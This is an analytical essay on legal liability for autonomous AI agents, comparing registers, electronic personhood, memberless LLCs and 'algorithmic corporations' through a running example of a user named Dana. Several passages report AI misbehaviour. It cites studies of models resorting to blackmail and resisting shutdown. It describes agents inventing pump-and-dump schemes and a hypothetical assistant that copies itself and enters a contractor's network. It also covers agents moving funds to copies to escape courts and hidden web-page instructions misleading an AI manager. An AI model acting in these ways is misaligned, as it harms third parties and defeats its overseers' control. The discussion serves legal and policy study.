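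Registers of company owners involve the same conflict. Knobel notes that few countries let the public search them, and blames this on "the weaponization of privacy." The case for public access seems stronger for companies than for shoppers, because company owners get limited liability in exchange for disclosure, while a person who sends an agent to buy shoes gets nothing similar.

Cost is another objection. An agent may exist for 20 milliseconds, and a single task may involve thousands of them. Checking a passport for each would make no sense when many of their payments are worth only cents. The usual reply is to check the person once and apply the result to all of that person's agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a system in which an agent's helpers are listed under its entry and have no more authority than it has.

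Hadfield and colleagues would also base the requirements on the risk, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They do not want bank-style checks across the whole economy because they consider them onerous and hard to apply evenly. They suggest that developers start by training agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has told them to use it. Lighter rules for small transactions would help, although an owner could split a large transaction into small ones to qualify. Fixed costs also weigh more on small operators. Under the June draft of S. 5051, a hobbyist with one agent would have to register, just as Meta would.

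Evasion is a harder problem, because people who plan to cheat will not register truthfully. A fraudster can pay a nominee to sign, and Knobel expects that an AI agent could hire one too. Knobel replies that there would then be at least one human to hold liable, which might make people more reluctant to lend their names. But someone who signs for a small fee may have little to lose in court. The record of company ownership registers is also a reason to doubt that the names will be accurate.

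Supporters can also reply that a register does not have to include every agent if businesses refuse unregistered ones. That works for cars because anyone can see a missing license plate. It is much harder to spot an AI agent that clicks through a shop's web pages, as most of those in Forter's count did. A shop that wanted to refuse unregistered agents there would have to make all its customers prove they are human, which Hadfield and colleagues list among the drawbacks of identity systems. The rule is more likely to work where software has to use a dedicated channel, such as a payment protocol or the interfaces that S. 5051 would require.

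### Dana's entry in the register

Dana runs her agent without a company, so the rules on beneficial owners do not apply to her. S. 5051 would treat her as a provider because she operates the agent for herself, but only if the agent used one of the very large platforms. Under the license-plate design, the client would have an identifier and could ask the registry for her name. With $300,000 at stake, a court order would be worth the expense.

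Dana might benefit almost as much as the client. If her agent had dealt only with registered agents, she could find the operator of the one it hired and try to recover part of what she pays the client. She could also have asked that operator for a tax form and avoided the bill for tax she failed to withhold. But her agent would have had fewer translators to choose from, and might have paid more.

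## The view that AI agents should be legal persons, and the case against it

A register doesn't help with an ownerless agent, because there is no person to name in it. Some scholars would therefore hold the agent itself answerable. The agent would own the money in its wallet and make contracts in its own name, and a cheated customer would sue the agent instead of searching for a human behind it. The European Parliament once asked for a study of legal personhood for AI but later dropped the idea, and some US states now forbid it.

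### What legal personhood consists of

A legal person does not have to be conscious, or even alive. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) describes two leading theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties, so a legislature could make almost anything a legal person. On the bundle theory, which Liebman finds in the work of the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, personhood is a cluster of separate capacities, and an entity can have some without the others. A child can own a house, for example, but usually can't make a binding contract to sell it.

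The capacities that matter for an AI agent are owning property, making contracts and being sued. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Joel Leibo and three colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, base their case on the bundle theory. They want to give AI agents only the parts of the bundle that solve a practical problem, an approach they call "sanctionability without suffrage." Someone can hold this view and still think AI agents feel nothing.

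The three capacities depend on each other. If an agent could be sued but could not own anything, a customer who won would collect nothing.

### Slaves, ships and companies

Both sides cite precedents, the oldest of which is the *peculium*, the Roman fund that capped what an owner owed for a slave's trading. The slave was not a legal person, so an unpaid creditor sued the owner. The cap let owners leave a slave to trade without close supervision, but it did not protect an owner who had ordered the deal or put the slave in charge of a business. An owner who had profited from the deal had to pay up to the amount of the profit.

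The comparison is ugly, since the slave was a human being, but it works in one respect, because the slave, like an AI agent, used judgment in dealing with someone else's money. It supports separate funds for AI agents better than it supports personhood, since the Romans kept the owner as the defendant and so did not provide for a trader with no owner. Dana might not have benefited from the cap, because she put her agent in charge of a translation business.

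Maritime law comes closer to the case of an ownerless agent. A creditor can sue a ship in an action *in rem*, meaning against a thing, without having to find its owner. A court can have the ship arrested and, if the owner doesn't appear, sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues explain that the practice arose because ships can do great damage while their owners are far away or hidden behind shell companies.

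However, a ship is expensive, has to come into port and cannot copy itself, while an agent's software may be worth nothing to a buyer and another copy can keep running elsewhere. The agent's wallet is more like a ship than its software is, provided a court can get the keys. Seizing a wallet doesn't require much legal personhood either. In 2025 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn filed a forfeiture case against about 127,271 bitcoin, which did not make the bitcoin a legal person.

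Supporters most often cite the company as a precedent. It has no mind of its own, yet it can own property, borrow money and commit crimes. Lawmakers gave companies these capacities because they were useful, and supporters propose doing the same for AI agents. But people own and run companies. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) points out that shareholders, directors and officers can be held to account through legal duties, while an AI system has no such people built into it. When a court fines a company, its owners lose money and may replace the managers, but a fine on an ownerless agent has no such effect on anyone.

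### Europe's "electronic persons"

In a 1992 article, *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. One objection was that an AI trustee that lost the money could neither repay it nor be punished. Solum replied that insurance could cover the loss. He considered separately whether an AI could claim constitutional rights, so the debate has distinguished between duties and rights almost from the start.

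Politicians took up the idea a quarter of a century later. In February 2017 the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider several ways of compensating people whom robots harm. The Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool, and that the usual rules might then fail to identify anyone who had to pay. This concern covered contracts as well as accidents, since machines could now choose trading partners and negotiate terms.

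Paragraph 59 lists the options:

- (a) compulsory insurance for certain kinds of robot, as for cars;
- (b) a compensation fund with a wider purpose than covering uninsured damage;
- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly buy insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot;
- (e) a registration number with which anyone dealing with a robot could look up its fund, the limits on its liability and the names of the contributors;
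- (f) in the long run, a legal status for at least the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause."

Only the last of these involves personhood, and the Parliament asked the Commission only to study it. The same resolution states that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot." It also defines a smart robot as having some physical form, so Dana's translation software would not have qualified. A victim who already had the insurance, the fund and the register would have gained little from electronic personhood.

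Even so, more than 150 experts signed an open letter to the Commission in the spring of 2018 that called the status proposed in option (f) "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote the letter, which had 257 signatures by June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). The signatories thought the Parliament had overrated what robots could do and was wrong to assume that nobody could prove who was liable for damage robots caused.

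They also rejected each existing model for the new status, according to the translation in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* A robot with the status of a human being would acquire rights to dignity and pay, which would conflict with human rights. The company model requires people to represent and direct the company. A trust would be complicated and would still ultimately need a human trustee.

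The first of these arguments is weak, because a duty to pay damages does not imply a right to dignity. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that it was circular, since it amounts to saying that granting robots human rights would violate human rights. The argument about companies is better, but it shows only that an electronic person would be something new. As for trusts, Solum had already questioned whether the trustee must be human.

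The European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies rejected personhood on more practical grounds in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). It concluded that existing persons or companies can generally be held responsible for the risks behind any harm, and that where they can't, new laws aimed at people would work better than a new kind of person.

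The group's best argument concerns a self-driving car that is liable in place of its operator. Accident victims get paid only if somebody insures the car or gives it assets. If that money is too little, they will seek the rest from whoever benefits from the car, and courts will have to decide when to allow this, as they already do with companies. If the money is enough, the car's personhood "would be a mere formality," because victims receive what ordinary liability and insurance would have paid them anyway.

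That is hard to answer as long as the operator is known. If the operator has vanished, the victim can still collect from a car that has its own assets. But someone must have provided those assets, and a law that can require people to fund a car can also require them to insure it, without making the car a legal person.

The experts would instead make operators strictly liable for risky technology, mainly machines that move around in public. That would not help Dana's client, because strict liability typically covers physical harm and not purely financial losses. The experts' other main proposal would help more, because an operator who uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper would be liable for it as they would be for the helper. Ayres and Balkin proposed much the same for AI agents.

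In October 2020 the European Parliament voted 626 to 25 for *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which states that it is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems." Parliament now reasoned that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. If nobody can trace the harm to a particular decision, the law can hold liable everyone who creates, maintains or controls the risk. If a system has several operators, the victim could demand full compensation from any of them, and the operators would then divide the amount among themselves.

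Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020), in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, argued that the Parliament was wrong to reject personhood. Personhood has not returned to the EU's agenda, but the operator regime that the Parliament preferred never became law either. The Commission proposed a narrower AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Baeyaert attributes the withdrawal to disagreement among member states and resistance from companies.

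### The case for a defendant made of software

Leibo and colleagues think that AI agents will often lack the named human sponsor that most plans for registers rely on. An owner can die while the agent keeps running, or hide behind anonymous companies. Even a known owner may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and so keep the profits while strangers bear the losses. They imagine an AI that people trust to judge some kind of dispute and that keeps running after its owner dies. It may work well for years, then stop doing so when the AI or the world around it changes.

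They propose sanctioning the agent itself when nobody can find a human to hold responsible. Each agent would need a registered title to do business, and a court could seize the title and the agent's money. Companies that run AI models would check a list of sanctioned agents before serving anyone, and other agents that dealt with a listed agent would risk sanctions themselves.

Some of this would work, because a small number of firms supply the most capable models. However, it would work through those firms refusing to serve the agent, which they could do without anyone calling it a person. An agent running on an openly available model could ignore them. Leibo and colleagues also worry that poor people might sell their identity credentials to AI agents. Their system would have to prevent such a market, because a sanctioned agent could regain access by buying credentials.

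Gerhard Wagner, a German law professor, made an economic argument in *Robot, Inc.* (2019) for letting victims sue the machine itself. When several firms supply the hardware, software, data and updates, a victim may be unable to tell whose mistake caused the harm. If the machine is the defendant, the victim doesn't have to prove which firm was careless. The machine's fund or insurer pays, and the firms work out among themselves who should contribute.

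Wagner also saw that the threat of damages would not make a machine more careful. It would make the people who design and use the machine more careful only if they bore the cost through their payments into the fund or for insurance. If the machine's liability were limited to a small fund, those people could take risks at everyone else's expense. He therefore tied the idea to minimum assets or compulsory insurance.

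The amount of insurance the law requires affects how much developers gain from making agents safer. Suppose that each year one agent in a thousand causes a loss of $300,000. Full insurance must cost at least $300 per agent, and a developer that halves the failure rate saves its customers $150. If the law requires only $20,000 of cover, the premium can fall to $20, and the same improvement saves $10. Victims bear the other $280 per agent, and the developer has much less reason to improve. Compensation for victims and the incentive for developers therefore depend mostly on the insurance requirement, which a legislature could impose on operators without making agents legal persons.

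### Hiding behind the software

The best-known critique is *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They accept that a legislature could give an AI some of the rights and duties of a legal person, but they think this would be a mistake because people would use the AI to shield themselves from liability. They point to the International Tin Council, an organization of governments that bought tin to hold up its price. When it ran out of money in 1985, it owed banks and brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. English courts ruled that the governments did not owe these debts because the council was legally separate from them. The creditors eventually settled for part of what they had lost.

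An operator could do the same on a smaller scale by giving a risky agent a nearly empty wallet. Kate Darling, an expert on robot ethics, similarly told Gizmodo that personhood "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers."

Supporters can reply that personhood does not have to excuse anyone. The law could let a victim sue both the agent and its operator, or require the agent to hold enough money to cover claims. The first option meets the objection but removes much of the appeal of personhood, since the victim must again find the operator. The second leaves lawmakers to decide how much money is enough, and operators will lobby for a low figure.

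Leibo and colleagues would limit legal personhood mostly to agents that can't be traced to a human. This could reward operators for hiding, since one who hides would lose only what is in the agent's wallet, while one who can be found might owe the full damages. But a hidden operator today may not lose even that, so the proposal would still help victims as long as they could sue the operator if they later found them.

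### Nothing to punish

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also fear that artificial persons could violate other people's rights and could not be held to account. An AI agent cannot go to prison, and a fine probably would not deter it. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject the view that AI systems are "mere tools" but likewise insist that existing persons must ultimately bear liability.

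Supporters of legal personhood reply that sanctions can be useful even if the agent feels nothing. Leibo and colleagues note that a sanction can take a faulty agent out of service or give it feedback to learn from. They also cite Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that the threat of losing property can deter an AI that owns some. This could work for an agent that needs money to reach its goal, because a fine would make the goal harder to reach.

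The threat of losing its money deters an agent much less if the agent can move that money to a copy of itself before a court acts. The threat also works only on agents that care about keeping what they own, and caring about that would create the conflict of interest that worries Kolt. For agents with human operators, it seems simpler to threaten the operators.

### From duties to rights

Some critics worry that an agent with legal duties would soon have supporters demanding rights for it. Desai and Riedl are wary even of applying agency law to software, partly because treating software as a human representative helps people who want to argue that it is conscious. Leibo and colleagues favor a limited form of personhood, but they expect pressure for rights from users attached to AI companions. They describe an online community whose members say they are in relationships with AI characters and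 grieve when an old model is retired. They think such users could easily present a demand for continued support as a demand for rights.

Supporters answer that lawmakers can grant one capacity and withhold the others. The history of existing legal persons offers some support to each side. People have sued ships in American courts for two centuries, and no one has sought voting rights for ships. But American companies, which started with a few commercial powers, have acquired constitutional rights, and in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that they may spend money on election campaigns as a form of free speech. Companies had owners and managers who stood to gain from those rights and could pay lawyers to argue for them. Firms that sell AI agents might have similar reasons to seek rights for their products.

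The objection also assumes that rights for AI would be a mistake, but not everyone agrees. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes that Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain" and criticizes state laws that treat the matter as settled.

### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022. AI was not the main concern then, but it has since become the main target. Liebman recounts that the Idaho law's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The state texts differ a good deal in what they do.

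| State | What the text does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars granting personhood to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" for the state's code, after lawmakers removed a ban from the bill | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Bars any governmental entity from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI, animals, land and more | In force since May 2024 |
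| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from "person," "life" and "natural person" | Passed in April 2026 and reportedly signed |
| Oklahoma | Would bar personhood for AI | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio | Would declare AI "nonsentient" and bar it from legal personhood | Still pending in June 2026 |

North Dakota's final law forbids nothing, as Liebman shows, though news reports often count the state among those with a ban. Tennessee's status is less clear. The Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* describes the bill's text, and AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it. But The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending at the end of June, along with bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington.

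Utah's law is the broadest. Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the "rights and obligations" of an individual or of any other legal person, so it seems to rule out even a status made up only of duties, which is roughly what the European Parliament had in mind. If another country made AI agents legal persons and required them to carry insurance, a Utah court might have to refuse to treat such an agent as a defendant.

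Laws like these are ordinary statutes, which a legislature can repeal whenever it has the votes, so The Regulatory Review overstates their effect when it complains that they close the question permanently. They have little immediate effect on disputes, because no American court treats an AI system as a person.

A law that only denies AI legal personhood also does not establish who is liable for what an AI agent does. Representative Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, compared AI to a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The comparison implies that the user is responsible, but a ban alone does not make that the law. Some drafts go further. One from the Missouri House of Representatives would keep those who deploy AI responsible for its safety features and stop them from using automation as a basis for conduct that the law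 prohibits.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would matter most to Dana. Its sponsor is Representative Thad Claggett, who chairs the House technology committee. The bill would stop AI systems from owning property, managing a company or marrying, and would make owners and users responsible for the harm their systems cause. It will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it before the two-year session ends on December 31, 2026.

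These laws do not apply to companies, even though companies are not human either. Utah recognizes some organizations that run on blockchain software as legal entities that can sue and be sued. Linda Halsey, whose article Liebman cites, thinks Idaho should repeal its ban because the ban conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI operates.

### Dana's agent as a legal person

If Ohio instead made Dana's agent a legal person that owned the $70,000 in its wallet, the client would sue the agent and could collect at most $70,000, less any tax the agent owed on its income. The client would lose at least the remaining $230,000, even if Dana owned a valuable house. Under the tool view, the client could try to reach the house.

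Requiring the agent to carry $300,000 of insurance would solve that problem, but so would requiring Dana to carry the same policy.

Personhood would be more useful against the agent that Dana's agent hired, because nobody can identify the hired agent's operator. Dana could sue that agent under its wallet address and ask a court to seize whatever it held. Even if she won, she would collect nothing if the agent had already sent the money to a copy of itself.

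Dana built up the business to earn money, but if the agent owns its income, she also needs a legal right to take some of it out. Lawmakers would have to decide how much she could withdraw while customers still had claims, and whether she had to return what she had taken if the agent later ran out of money. Company law already has rules on both questions.

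## The view that AI agents should act through companies with human owners

A company can already hold money, make contracts, sue and be sued, so an AI agent could do business through one without anyone having to decide whether software is a person. If Dana formed a company, put the wallet in its name and let her agent run the business, her clients would have a defendant that courts already recognize. Some lawyers think American law already allows such a company to have no human owner, while others would use companies to tie every AI agent to a human owner.

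### A company with no members

Software cannot run every kind of company. Delaware, the legal home of many large American firms, requires a corporation's directors to be human beings. The rules are looser for a limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners, called members, decide how to run it in a private contract, the operating agreement, and the law lets them write almost anything into it. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested that software with its own money could use an LLC with no members as its legal form. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, explains how to set one up:

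1. A founder files the usual papers with a state and becomes the only member of a new LLC.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the rights to the software, and any machine that belongs with it, to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members left.

The LLC can then buy a house or sue over a broken contract, and nobody inside it can overrule the software. The software can be simple, and Bayern mentions a program that brokers cloud computing. The software would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, but the founder could put one on retainer before leaving.

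The dispute is mostly about the fourth step. Under the uniform LLC act, a model that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 days in a row without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change, because it is not on the act's list of dissolution rules that nobody may change. Even a dissolved LLC still exists while somebody winds up its affairs, which can take years, and it can sue and defend itself during that time.

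Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that courts would not accept an LLC without members. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons," so Scherer concludes that an LLC with no members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires," and that the same statute describes cases in which an LLC survives the loss of its last member. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default deadline for finding one.

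Bayern seems to have the better case on the wording of the statutes. But rules like Virginia's exist for "shelf" LLCs, which people form and keep until they need them. A judge could accept an empty company that has no owner yet and still object to one that trades for years without an owner.

Bayern answers that the question would probably reach a court late. Suppose an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbors find out and object eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. A judge who dissolved the LLC would have to decide who gets the house, and it is unclear what the neighbors could sue for. Judges therefore have good reason to leave a harmless company alone. But if the company owes a client $300,000, the client has a claim and good reason to ask the court to look for a human to hold responsible.

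Even if courts required LLCs to have members, founders could get close to the same result. Two LLCs could each be the other's only member. Or a founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to promise to vote no. A dishonest founder could invent a member, since operating agreements are private.

A company without human members needs only one state to allow it, because American courts by convention apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal governance. Ohio could still tax a Virginia LLC, regulate its sales and let customers sue it, but would not normally ask whether the LLC had a human member.

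### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, agrees that software can control a company but thinks human survival may depend on preventing this. LoPucki expects companies without human controllers to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over human-controlled companies because software doesn't risk prison. Software could also trade and grow rich under a company's identity without anyone noticing that it was software.

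A company controlled by an AI could choose the law that governs it by changing its type or nationality. Regulators would have trouble spotting it, because they usually can't see who controls a private company. To take these powers away, lawmakers would have to amend thousands of company laws. In a passage reprinted in Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018), LoPucki concludes that company law is more likely to help AI control people than to help people control AI.

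Bayern and LoPucki describe much the same loophole but disagree about how much it matters. LoPucki's warning is most convincing for companies with no members, because an honest founder who wants to keep the profits has little reason to withdraw. Bayern offers an honest use, a fund that automatically pays people who produce mathematical proofs that a computer can check, but few businesses are like that. However, criminals can already hide behind a nominee, which is simpler than writing software that can run a company. LoPucki reasoned from incentives, with no record of such companies to draw on.

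### Laws for companies that run on code

Several states have changed their business laws to accommodate companies run by code (Reyes, 2021). Wyoming and Tennessee recognize decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, whose participants make decisions through a program on a blockchain. In Wyoming, a DAO that meets the statutory conditions counts as a kind of LLC.

These laws guarantee little human contact. The founding papers of a Wyoming LLC must give its name and its registered agent, the person or firm in the state that accepts court papers on its behalf, but they do not have to name the owners. Someone cheated by a Wyoming DAO would know where to send a lawsuit but might not learn who votes in the organization or profits from it. The registered agent does not owe the DAO's debts. Companies formed in the United States do not have to report their beneficial owners to the federal government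 either, because the Treasury has exempted them.

### The algorithmic corporation

In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose the "algorithmic corporation," or A-corp, a new kind of company that AI agents would run and humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The founders would have to disclose who owned it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land.

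In an ordinary company, outsiders check whether someone can sign a contract by asking who appointed that person. This doesn't work for software that copies itself and vanishes. The A-corp would instead have a digital certificate, which works like a signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The owner gives the key to an AI manager, and the manager can issue limited passes to other AI agents. One agent might be allowed to read the company's settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100.

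A public registry would store the matching public keys and the limits on each pass. Before accepting an order, a shop's software would check the signature against the registry, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine. The check would fail if the agent had exceeded its limit.

Under this design, an act is legally the company's if, and only if, it carries a valid signature. The company could not avoid responsibility for a bad order by blaming a rogue subagent, because the law would not recognize subagents. Most disputes about actual and apparent authority would disappear.

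It is less clear how easily a victim could learn the owner's name. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want ownership on the public record, but they also compare the certificate to a credit card, and a merchant normally needs a court order to identify a cardholder.

### Which human, and which AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib begin with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults models from other companies and improves the connection. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his connection has been using a defense contractor's network. Thin identity would let the FBI identify the person behind each AI agent involved, while thick identity would let it identify which AI, with which goals, made the decision.

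They think holding people liable is not enough, even when everyone knows who the people are. An owner may be dead, abroad or broke. More importantly, a careful owner often cannot prevent the harm. An AI agent's goals come from its training, its developer's instructions, its user's request and whatever else it encounters, and nobody controls how these combine. They cite simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. They compare the owner to Walmart and the AI agent to a Walmart employee who commits a murder for his own reasons. Suing Walmart may be right if it hired carelessly, but the employee was best placed to prevent the crime, so the law has to deter him too.

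A penalty works only if it falls on the one who made the choice. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not stop Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to punish both to deter either. With AI agents, it is hard to know which case applies. In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, found that models that resisted being shut down resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib take this as a sign that some models care about their copies.

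Supporters of A-corps hope to avoid this question by relying on the threat of losing property. AI agents need computing power to run, and computing power costs money, so a court that takes an A-corp's money puts at risk whatever goals the agents running it have.

This also gives the AI manager a reason to be careful about sharing control. If an agent whose task is to book a flight to Istanbul gives the master key to a copy that has been told to book one to Copenhagen, the copy may spend the money on the wrong ticket. The first agent would do better to start by letting the copy compare taxi prices, then give it more power as it proves reliable. Managers will still sometimes choose badly, and their companies will run out of money and close. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with stable goals, although no human has decided how many AI agents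 each company contains or what goals those agents have.

### Why the authors would make it compulsory

Some businesses would ask for an A-corp's certificate even if no law required it, because they want someone to sue if a deal goes wrong. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib give four reasons why these voluntary checks won't be enough. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car never chose to deal with it. A deceptive agent may present forged credentials. Some customers, such as money launderers, prefer an agent nobody can trace. And many honest businesses would rather not check, because checking costs money and can lose them a sale.

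Under this proposal, AI agents that take economically significant actions would have to belong to a registered A-corp and show its certificate, and the businesses they deal with would have to verify it, as banks verify their customers. People shopping for themselves would face no new checks. A business that skipped the check might share liability for any resulting harm, unregistered agents would lose access to ordinary financial services, and presenting a false certificate could be a crime. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, health care, critical infrastructure and driving.

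Such a law would also be their main answer to LoPucki's concern that companies will move to the jurisdiction with the loosest rules. An A-corp formed abroad would still need American customers and computing power, and the law could deny it both unless it met American standards. This would be a stronger deterrent than a voluntary register could provide. But, as with registration, a shop cannot verify an agent that it mistakes for a human customer.

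### Evidence, keys and owners

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib offer an online simulation in which language models change their behavior as the legal payoffs change. This supports the claim that AI agents respond to incentives, but no experiment has shown that groups of agents would organize themselves into stable companies. They rely on the example of ordinary firms to argue that groups would do so. But an ordinary firm can sue or prosecute an employee who empties its accounts, while an A-corp would have no legal recourse against an AI agent that misused the powers it had been given.

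Weeding out bad companies also harms some of their customers. An A-corp that collapses because its manager trusted the wrong agent will often still owe its customers money.

The plan also depends on AI managers having something to lose, but the profits belong to the human owner. If the owner takes the money out every month, the manager has little to protect, and a customer with a claim against the company can collect little. In a footnote, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib concede that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's might take out everything and close the company. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might pay its AI agents a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the money on their own goals, but few people who buy software to translate documents will want to do that.

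An AI agent that wants to keep its money may still break the law. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib themselves cite research in which AI agents that traded stocks developed pump-and-dump schemes, pushing up a price to sell at the top, without anyone asking them to. A fine deters such an agent only if it is likely and large enough to cancel the profit, and a company with $70,000 cannot lose more than that. An agent that could reach its goal with one harmful act might not care what happened to the company afterward. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib promise to discuss catastrophic one-time harms and criminals who switch identities, but never do.

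One objection to letting AI agents own property is that it would make a dangerous AI stronger. Supporters reply that courts can seize property they can see, and that an AI agent has less to gain from breaking the law if it can get rich lawfully. This is reasonable as long as the AI agent cannot defeat the courts and can earn more lawfully than by breaking the law.

The certificate proves that somebody used the key, but not who used it. Under the A-corp rule, an order signed by a thief would seem to bind the company, whereas under the electronic-transactions statutes the owner can try to show that a hacker sent it. The A-corp rule suits shops and gives owners a reason to guard their keys. The company can cancel a stolen pass, but it will often learn of the theft only after the money is gone. An AI manager could also sign a bad order itself after reading instructions that an attacker had hidden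 in a web page, and the registry would show nothing unusual.

If several AI agents share one key, a manager trying to find the culprit can't tell from the records which of them acted. Registered companies could also rent out their certificates to agents that can't get their own, as nominees rent out their names. The victim could then sue the company, but it would probably have no assets.

The most serious gap concerns harm outside contracts. A shop can reject an unsigned order, but an AI agent that breaks into a computer has no reason to sign what it does. If unsigned acts were never attributed to the company, an A-corp could avoid liability by doing harm without using its certificate. Courts would have to attribute such acts in some other way, and would again face the problems of tracing an act to an agent and an agent to a person.

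Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would give the owners limited liability, so that they normally lose only what they put into the company. An owner would pay more if they ordered the wrongdoing, carelessly created a harmful AI system, mixed the company's money with their own or left the company with too little of it. The three argue that making owners pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented deters nothing, and that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps. But the second reason no longer applies once the law makes A-corps compulsory. They say they are "not dogmatists" on the point and would accept unlimited liability if experience favored it.

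### A separate shell and a tax on harm

In *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues also propose putting AI into separate companies, mainly to tax it. They count an AI system as autonomous if neither its programmers nor the company that owns it can dictate, replicate or predict what it will do. That definition covers ChatGPT, and probably the software behind most AI agents. Owners would be strictly liable for everything the system did unless they placed it in a shell company with no other assets. The paper expects nearly every owner to do this. The AI itself would be the legal person and the taxpayer, so this part of the plan is close to electronic personhood.

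The tax rate would depend on how much harm the system did. An index might measure, for example, how often a chatbot makes false statements or how much copyrighted work it uses. The owner would do the first assessment, and the Internal Revenue Service would audit it. Avi-Yonah and colleagues model the index on the ratings that investors use to judge companies' environmental and social records. If the tax worked perfectly, it would raise nothing, because owners would have removed the harm.

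Supporters of having AI agents act through companies with human owners prefer this approach to lawsuits, which are slow and expensive. Authors sued Google over its scanning of books and lost after about a decade, by which time Google's search engine dominated the market. A newspaper as large as the New York Times can afford to sue an AI company, but most people whom a chatbot defames can't.

The countries where the users are located would collect the tax, because an AI system's programmers, owner and servers can be anywhere. Avi-Yonah and colleagues would locate the users with rules the OECD has already drafted for digital services.

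A harm index would suit a chatbot with millions of users better than a small business's agent, because a few hundred jobs a year are not enough to measure a failure rate. A tax on income, even at 60%, would also collect nothing from a harmful system that makes no profit. An owner could eliminate the shell company's profit by having it pay a large license fee to another of the owner's companies.

The shell company causes the biggest problem for victims. An owner who faced strict liability could escape it by forming a company that held only software. Avi-Yonah and colleagues compare this to the way companies separated their asbestos businesses to limit their liability. The tax would go to the government, and a victim would have a claim against the shell.

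### Dana's company

Suppose Dana formed an ordinary Ohio LLC with herself as its only member and put the agent in charge. The client's contract would be with the LLC, which would have $70,000. To reach Dana's own property, the client would have to persuade a court to disregard the company or prove that Dana had been careless. If neither worked, the client could collect no more than if the agent were a legal person. Dana's income tax would stay the same, because federal tax law normally disregards an LLC with one owner and treats the $50,000 as hers.

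If she then withdrew and left the LLC with no members, she would also give up her right to the profits, unless she had arranged to take them out as, say, a fee for the software. The client could still pursue the $70,000, but there would be no owner to pursue. It would be unclear how to tax the LLC, since the federal rules classify LLCs by whether they have one owner or several.

Like a register, compulsory A-corps would give Dana someone to pursue over the agent that her agent hired, though the company might have no money.

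The A-corp registry could also have prevented the loss. Under agency law, a private instruction to refuse legal documents did not protect Dana, because the client could not have known about it. If the registry had listed that restriction, the client's software would have rejected the deal. A spending limit would have helped much less, because an agent that may commit the company to $10,000 can still accept a $2,000 translation job, and the damages for doing it badly can be $300,000.

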